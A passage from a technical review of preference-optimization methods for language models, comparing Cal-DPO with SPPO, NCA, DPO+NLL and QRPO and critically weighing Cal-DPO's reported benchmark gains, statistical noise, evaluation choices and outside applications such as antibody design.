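The methods differ in the rest of the loss and in the training procedure. SPPO has no preference term, and it runs in rounds. In each round, the current policy writes several responses to every prompt, a preference model compares them, and the trained policy becomes the reference for the next round. The target for a response is (win rate − 1/2)/β. At β = 0.1, a response that wins 70% of its comparisons has a target of +2, while Cal-DPO would assign it +5 or −5 depending on whether it was preferred to the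 one response it is paired with in the dataset.

SPPO's derivation also shows what the targets assume about Z. Wu and colleagues start from the correct target, which includes log Z, and then replace that term with 1/(2β). They justify this by assuming that one response in each pair is certain to win, and that either response is equally likely to be that one. Over many independent comparisons, every response would then win half the time, so there would be nothing to learn. If a consistent ranking decides the comparisons instead, a response's win rate is its quantile, and QRPO's formula gives the exact value of log Z, which is 7.7 rather than 5 at β = 0.1. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the right constant depends on the preference model. Cal-DPO's stand-in rewards implicitly include the same constant, since rewards of 1 and 0 with log Z = 1/(2β) give the same targets.

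A later variant, *S-SPPO* (2026), adjusts the margin, which Cal-DPO keeps fixed, according to how similar the winning and losing responses are in meaning.

### NCA sets the level by classification

Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) controls the level of each response without a squared error. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, set up a guessing game: a response comes from either the optimal policy or the reference policy, and the model has to tell which. The correct odds are π*/π_ref. Learning to guess well therefore means learning this ratio for each response separately, so a shift shared by both responses changes the loss. For one preference pair, the loss is

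L_NCA = −log σ(βa) − ½ log σ(−βa) − ½ log σ(−βb)

The term with full weight raises the chosen log ratio, and the two with half weight lower both log ratios. The resulting pushes, in the notation used for DPO and Cal-DPO, are

d_w = β(1 − (3/2)·σ(βa))

d_l = (β/2)·σ(βb)

The upward push on the chosen response stops when σ(βa) = 2/3, or a = (log 2)/β. This value is 6.9 at β = 0.1 and 693 at β = 0.001, somewhat above Cal-DPO's targets of 5 and 500. The downward push on the rejected response weakens as b falls but never reaches zero. At β = 0.1 and b = −50, about 1% of its initial strength remains.

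At the start of training, NCA pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal strength, β/4, so NCA and Cal-DPO both take their first step in the same direction as DPO. The two losses act differently once both responses have become less likely. For the pair (−10, −14) at β = 0.1, NCA pushes the chosen response up about six times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down, while Cal-DPO pushes both up. NCA's pushes never exceed β in size. Cal-DPO's pushes grow in proportion to the distance from the target, so at moderate β a few extreme or mislabelled pairs can dominate a batch.

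NCA is also guaranteed to handle Z correctly, but only when β = 1. Chen, He and colleagues prove that, with unlimited model capacity, the learned reward equals the scaled true reward minus log Z. Their theorem treats the learned reward as the log ratio itself, whereas the practical loss multiplies the log ratio by β. In the earlier example, where good responses hold half the probability and can at most double, NCA's target at β = 0.1 would require them to become 1,024 times as likely. Like Cal-DPO's target, NCA's stopping point is a chosen setting, not an estimate of the RLHF optimum.

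NCA can use any number of scored responses per prompt, which is a practical advantage over pairwise training. UltraFeedback has four per prompt, and pairwise training discards two of them.

### Adding a likelihood term for the chosen response

The simplest remedy is to add −λ·log π(y_w|x) to DPO's loss, as Pang and colleagues did for mathematics. This method, often called DPO+NLL, adds a constant λ to the upward gradient on the chosen response's log-probability, however likely that response already is. It therefore suits chosen responses that are worth imitating word for word, such as verified solutions. Neither DPO+NLL nor DPO-Positive sets a target level for the rejected response.

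Theoretical support for adding a likelihood term to DPO is mixed. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that this combination has a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the responses of a single good policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs an example in which the combination still fails, so the guarantee must rest on further conditions that the example violates.

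Chen, Wu and colleagues keep the loss unchanged but, during training, rescale the gradients that raise the chosen response's probability and lower the rejected one's. This keeps the ratio between the two gradients in the range where the chosen response's probability does not fall. They call this "reward calibration", but unlike Cal-DPO, it does not set a value for the reward.

The table gives the log ratios that minimize each loss for a single pair, ignoring the constraint that probabilities cannot exceed 1. The last column compares the losses by their properties, not their benchmark scores.

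| Method | What it fixes | Resting point | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Order only | None; the margin keeps growing | General instruction-following, where a fall in the chosen response is often harmless |
| IPO | Margin | a − b = 1/(2β) | Near-certain verdicts, when the level does not matter |
| Cal-DPO | Margin and level | a ≈ +1/(2β), b ≈ −1/(2β) | A fixed set of pairs whose chosen responses must stay likely |
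| SPPO | Level of each response | (win rate − 1/2)/β | A preference model is available and the policy can generate new responses each round |
| NCA | Level of the chosen response | a = (log 2)/β; none for b | Noisy pairs, or several scored responses per prompt |
| DPO+NLL | No set value; raises the chosen response | None | Chosen responses worth imitating closely |
| QRPO | Level of each response, with Z included | q/β − log Z | A reward model or test suite can score samples from the reference policy |

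## Judging the reported benchmark gains

Xiao and colleagues report that Cal-DPO scored highest on every benchmark they tabulated. Its leads over DPO in school mathematics and instruction-following are too large to be due to chance, but most of its leads over the best competing method could be. Independent tests on language models are hard to find, and the most detailed use by other researchers is in antibody design.

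### The 2024 experiments

The main experiment trained Zephyr-7b-sft, a 7-billion-parameter chat model without prior preference training, on UltraFeedback and tested it on seven benchmarks. In this version of UltraFeedback, the chosen response is the one GPT-4 scored highest out of four, and the rejected response is picked at random from the other three. IFEval uses a program to check whether a model follows instructions, mostly about format. GSM8K contains school math problems, MATH contains competition problems, and ARC contains grade-school science questions. MMLU-Pro, BBH and GPQA test academic knowledge and harder reasoning.

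Two more experiments used human preferences and a smaller model, Pythia-2.8b. In one, the model learned to summarize Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), and in the other, to act as a helpful and harmless assistant (Anthropic-HH). GPT-4 compared its outputs with those of the starting model and with the chosen responses in the data, and the table below gives the average of the two win rates. In the last experiment, GPT-2 Large completed film reviews from IMDb, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward for positive ones.

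The baselines include CPO (contrastive preference optimization), which drops the reference policy and adds a likelihood term for the chosen response, and f-DPO, which replaces the KL divergence with other divergences.

| Test | Starting model | DPO | Best trained rival | Cal-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 3.21 | 10.49 | 13.32 (CPO) | 21.72 |
| GSM8K | 28.13 | 21.76 | 33.74 (SLiC) | 34.87 |
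| MATH | 2.04 | 1.36 | 2.15 (CPO) | 2.42 |
| ARC | 58.28 | 61.26 | 62.01 (f-DPO) | 63.23 |
| MMLU-Pro | 27.64 | 26.73 | 27.04 (CPO) | 28.38 |
| BBH | 41.09 | 43.27 | 43.27 (DPO) | 43.55 |
| GPQA | 29.36 | 28.44 | 28.45 (CPO) | 29.78 |
| TL;DR, average win rate | – | 64.40 | 66.01 (CPO) | 67.49 |
| Anthropic-HH, average win rate | – | 64.34 | 67.86 (CPO) | 69.07 |
| IMDb, reward | 0.539 | 0.617 | 0.632 (DPO-Positive) | 0.645 |

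Xiao and colleagues emphasize Cal-DPO's relative gains over the best rival method, which are 63.1% on IFEval and 12.5% on MATH. The absolute gains are 8.4 and 0.27 percentage points. On MATH, the model trained with Cal-DPO solves 2.42% of the problems, and the best rival solves 2.15%.

### Which leads exceed the noise

The score tables have no error bars, although the paper's checklist is marked "Yes" for reporting them. Chen, Wu and colleagues give standard errors for Mistral-7B, the model Zephyr is based on, on five of the same benchmarks: 0.42 on MMLU-Pro, about 0.45 on MATH, 1.33 on GSM8K, 1.43 on ARC and 3.0 on BBH. A standard error describes how much a score would vary with a different sample of similar questions.

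As a rough rule, one model's lead over another is unlikely to be due to chance if it exceeds 2.8 times the standard error of a single score. The factor is 1.96, for 95% confidence, times √2, because both scores are uncertain. The thresholds below for IFEval (541 prompts) and GPQA (448 questions) use the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion.

| Benchmark | Lead needed | Lead over DPO | Lead over best trained rival |
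|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 4.5 | 11.23 | 8.40 |
| GSM8K | 3.7 | 13.11 | 1.13 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1.2 | 1.65 | 1.34 |
| MATH | 1.2 | 1.06 | 0.27 |
| ARC | 4.0 | 1.97 | 1.22 |
| BBH | 8.3 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| GPQA | 6.0 | 1.34 | 1.33 |

Cal-DPO's lead over DPO passes on IFEval, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. Its lead over the strongest rival method passes clearly on IFEval and narrowly on MMLU-Pro. But every rival scored below the starting model on MMLU-Pro, and Cal-DPO beat that model by only 0.74, so it seems to have avoided the rivals' small loss rather than produced a gain.

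How to read the MATH result depends on which version of the test Xiao and colleagues used. The standard error that Chen and colleagues report implies a test of about 1,300 problems, where Cal-DPO's lead over CPO amounts to three or four problems. On the full test set of 5,000 problems, its lead over DPO would exceed the noise, but its lead over CPO still would not.

These thresholds may be too strict, because all the methods answered the same questions. Their scores therefore share some of the same chance error, and a question-by-question comparison could detect smaller differences. The thresholds may also be too lenient, because the standard errors leave out variation between training runs. Xiao and colleagues do not say which data they used to choose among their five values of β. Picking the best of five equally good runs by its benchmark score would raise that score by about 1.2 standard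 errors on average. They tuned the rival methods too, which should offset part of this advantage.

Cal-DPO came first among the six trained methods on all seven benchmarks. If the methods were equally good and the benchmarks independent, a method named in advance would do this only about once in 280,000 tries. A single model's scores are not independent, but the Cal-DPO model was probably better overall than the others in the table. Only repeated training runs could show whether Cal-DPO would produce the same result again.

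### What lies behind the GSM8K and IFEval leads

Cal-DPO scores 13 points higher than DPO on GSM8K, but about half of that gap is there because DPO made the model worse. DPO lowered the starting model's score by 6.4 points, while Cal-DPO raised it by 6.7. Both changes are larger than the noise. This fits the argument that a fall in the chosen response's likelihood is most harmful in mathematics.

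But SLiC reached 33.74 on GSM8K, although the loss Xiao and colleagues give for it depends only on the margin. Its hinge loss has zero gradient once a pair reaches the required margin, which may be enough to limit the damage. Most of the improvement over DPO on this test is therefore available without calibration.

The choice of baselines also limits what we can conclude from the benchmark table. DPO-Positive and DPO+NLL, two earlier remedies for falling likelihood, are included in the summarization, dialogue and film-review experiments but not in the mathematical ones, where they matter most. None of the experiments include SPPO or NCA, although Xiao and colleagues cite NCA. A comparison with SPPO's loss on the same fixed pairs would have been especially informative. That loss is identical to Cal-DPO's calibration term, so the comparison would have isolated the contribution of the preference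 term.

Cal-DPO has a large lead over every rival only on IFEval, but the scores there are unusually low. The starting model followed about 3% of the instructions. Many IFEval instructions concern simple features such as length or punctuation, so even a model that ignored them would satisfy some by accident. Such a low score suggests a technical fault, for example in the chat template or in how the model ends its answers. Xiao and colleagues used the same template for all methods, so the comparison may still be fair. But if there is such a fault, a rise from 10 to 22 could mean that it affected Cal-DPO's outputs less, rather than that the model got better at following instructions. Reading a few dozen outputs from each model would show whether this happened.

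### Win rates and film reviews

Cal-DPO's average win rate exceeds DPO's by 3.1 points on TL;DR and 4.7 on Anthropic-HH, and CPO's by 1.5 and 1.2 points. Xiao and colleagues do not state how many prompts GPT-4 judged, so readers cannot tell whether these gaps are larger than sampling noise. Against the chosen responses in Anthropic-HH, Cal-DPO won 64.61% of comparisons and DPO 59.35%. If the two win rates are treated as independent, about 650 prompts would be enough to distinguish them. The corresponding gap on TL;DR, 59.37% against 57.58%, would need about 5,800 prompts, and the gap between Cal-DPO and CPO on Anthropic-HH about 12,000. Cal-DPO's 59.37% on TL;DR also contradicts the paper's statement that it wins at least 60% of comparisons with the chosen responses.

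The judge was gpt-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. Language models used as judges can favour an answer because of its position, so evaluators usually vary the order. In at least five of the paper's printed examples, GPT-4 preferred Cal-DPO's answer when it came second. Xiao and colleagues do not say whether they varied the order in the full evaluation.

The same examples suggest that Cal-DPO wins some comparisons because DPO's output breaks down. One DPO summary repeats the word "cough" until it runs out of space, and one DPO reply repeatedly says that it is "not a good match". Cal-DPO's answers to the same prompts are short and coherent. Avoiding such breakdowns is a real benefit, but a better-tuned DPO run might avoid them too.

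Xiao and colleagues also found that adding the calibration term improved IPO and SLiC on Anthropic-HH. If β was 0.001, the SLiC result adds little new evidence, because Cal-SLiC and Cal-DPO are then almost the same loss.

The IMDb experiment needs no judge because the classifier defines the reward, which is the logarithm of the odds that a review is positive. The rise from DPO's 0.617 to Cal-DPO's 0.645 corresponds to a change in probability from about 65.0% to 65.6%. Cal-DPO also had the lowest perplexity, 32.31 against DPO's 34.21, which means its text was the most predictable under GPT-2. Low perplexity usually indicates fluency, but repetitive text can have it too.

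Cal-DPO also achieved a higher reward than PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used for RLHF, which scored 0.626. Xiao and colleagues take this to confirm their theory. But the RLHF objective also includes the KL penalty, so another method can get a higher reward simply by moving further from the reference policy. A fair test would compare rewards at the same KL divergence.

### How to read the reward curves

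The training curves give the most direct evidence that calibration works as intended. On UltraFeedback and TL;DR, both DPO and Cal-DPO lower the implicit reward of rejected responses and widen the margin between chosen and rejected responses. However, the implicit reward of chosen responses falls below zero under DPO, while under Cal-DPO it rises and stays positive.

The sign of the chosen reward can be compared between the two methods, but its size can be compared only if both methods multiply the log ratio by the same factor. The curves show averages, which can be positive even if the chosen reward is negative for many individual pairs.

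The curves do not show that a higher chosen reward caused the better benchmark scores. Cal-DPO's loss trains that reward directly, so the increase mainly confirms that the optimization worked. Plotting each method's final chosen log ratio against its GSM8K score would be a stronger test. SLiC would be especially informative because it nearly matched Cal-DPO on GSM8K without a target for the chosen response.

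### Tests by other researchers

Two papers from 2026 discuss Cal-DPO without running it. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) names it as a remedy for falling likelihood but leaves it out of its comparison of DPO variants. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly describes it as adapting the KL penalty to each sample, and compares its method only with DPO and a variant with a changing β.

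Pang, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, sorted by the difference between the two responses' scores. Performance fell as this difference shrank, and about half of UltraFeedback's pairs differ by less than one point. Cal-DPO uses the same targets for every pair, which may suit these near-ties badly, but Xiao and colleagues did not report comparing them with targets based on the actual scores.

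AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to general instructions, adds little evidence. Xiao and colleagues report their results on it only in a chart, which shows Cal-DPO ahead of both DPO and the starting model. The benchmark site Wizwand lists a length-corrected win rate of 4.56% for Cal-DPO, but without the model or settings used. For comparison, Pang, Zhu and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B scored 3.73% before preference training and 9.37% after DPO. Since scores depend heavily on the starting model, the 4.56% doesn't show whether Cal-DPO did better or worse than DPO would have.

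The most detailed outside use of Cal-DPO is in biology. In *Antigen-specific Antibody Multi-modal Foundation Model for Functional Antibody Design*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to train AAMFM, a model that designs the parts of an antibody that bind to a target molecule. They sampled 13,000 designs from their own fine-tuned model and scored them with two programs, one that predicts how well the antibody binds and folds and one that predicts how natural its sequence looks. They kept a pair of designs only if one beat the other on both scores, which left about 30,000 pairs.

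Cal-DPO raised the average binding-and-folding score from 0.870 to 0.892 and the naturalness score from −0.91 to −0.87. The same two scores defined the preferences, so some improvement was expected. Laboratory tests have yet to confirm that the antibodies bind better. The preference pairs also came from antibodies in RAbD, a benchmark collection that the team had excluded from earlier training to prevent leakage. If the reported scores are for the same antibodies, the model had trained on designs for the test cases.

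The score tables compare Cal-DPO with the fine-tuned starting model, not with DPO. Only the training curves include DPO, and they partly reproduce the pattern Xiao and colleagues reported in 2024. DPO made both the preferred and the rejected designs less likely, while Cal-DPO lowered the likelihood of the rejected designs and left the preferred ones about as likely as before. This result is weaker than Xiao and colleagues', in which the preferred responses became more likely, but it comes from a different team, model and field.

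Unlike the original loss, the version used by Shi, Wang and colleagues averaged log-probabilities over the tokens of each design instead of summing them, and kept β in the preference term, which affects the comparison. With averaging, a target of +5 would require each amino acid to become about 150 times as likely, which is possible only if the starting model gave it a probability below 0.7%. They do not report their β, so their results can't be used to choose β for the standard loss.

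### Evidence from "reward calibration"

Chen and colleagues' "reward calibration" pursues the same goal as Cal-DPO by rescaling gradients, so its results are evidence of how much preserving the chosen response helps. The largest gain is misleading because the DPO model used for comparison had apparently failed in training. On Mistral-7B, adding reward calibration to DPO raised the average over six benchmarks from 24.26 to 36.44. But the plain DPO model scored 22.70 on ARC and 11.66 on MMLU-Pro, close to what random guessing would achieve. A model trained with another method, DDRO, had exactly the same scores on these two benchmarks and on BBH, which suggests that both models had broken down.

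Cal-DPO helped much less where plain DPO worked. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose from 44.80 to 45.28. On Pythia-2.8B, the ARC score rose from 34.04 to 37.12, which is also within the noise. The twelve Mistral-7B runs that did not break down covered seven methods. They all scored between 36.4 and 38.2 on GSM8K, and their MATH scores varied by 0.9 points, about three times Cal-DPO's lead over CPO.

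The result was clearer for open-ended writing. With DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge, the Pythia-2.8B model trained with DPO and reward calibration had a win rate of 70.56% against its baseline on AlpacaEval 2. Adding reward calibration to a method that already kept the chosen response's probability high gave a win rate of only 51.43%. This supports the general idea of protecting that probability, at least in a small model, but it does not test Cal-DPO's fixed targets.

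### Adoption and on-policy training

AAMFM, whose code is public, is the clearest documented case of a model trained with Cal-DPO outside the original paper. TRL has no ready-made option for Cal-DPO, which probably limits wider use.

Xiao and colleagues left open how Cal-DPO performs in on-policy training, where the model learns from responses it generates during training. The antibody experiment is only a partial answer, because its pairs came from the starting model and were not replaced during training. SPPO already applies the calibration term to newly generated responses.

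The choice of reference policy matters in such a setup. The average log ratio over the current policy's own responses is its KL divergence from the reference, so with a fixed reference, new chosen and rejected responses will both tend to start with positive log ratios. Suppose both start at +20 and β is 0.1. The chosen response is then already above its target of +5, so the loss pushes it down with a strength of 29.5 and the rejected one with a strength of 50.5. SPPO avoids this by changing the reference after each round, which resets the log ratios to zero. An on-policy version of Cal-DPO would need to do the same or use a β small enough to put the chosen response's target far above +20.
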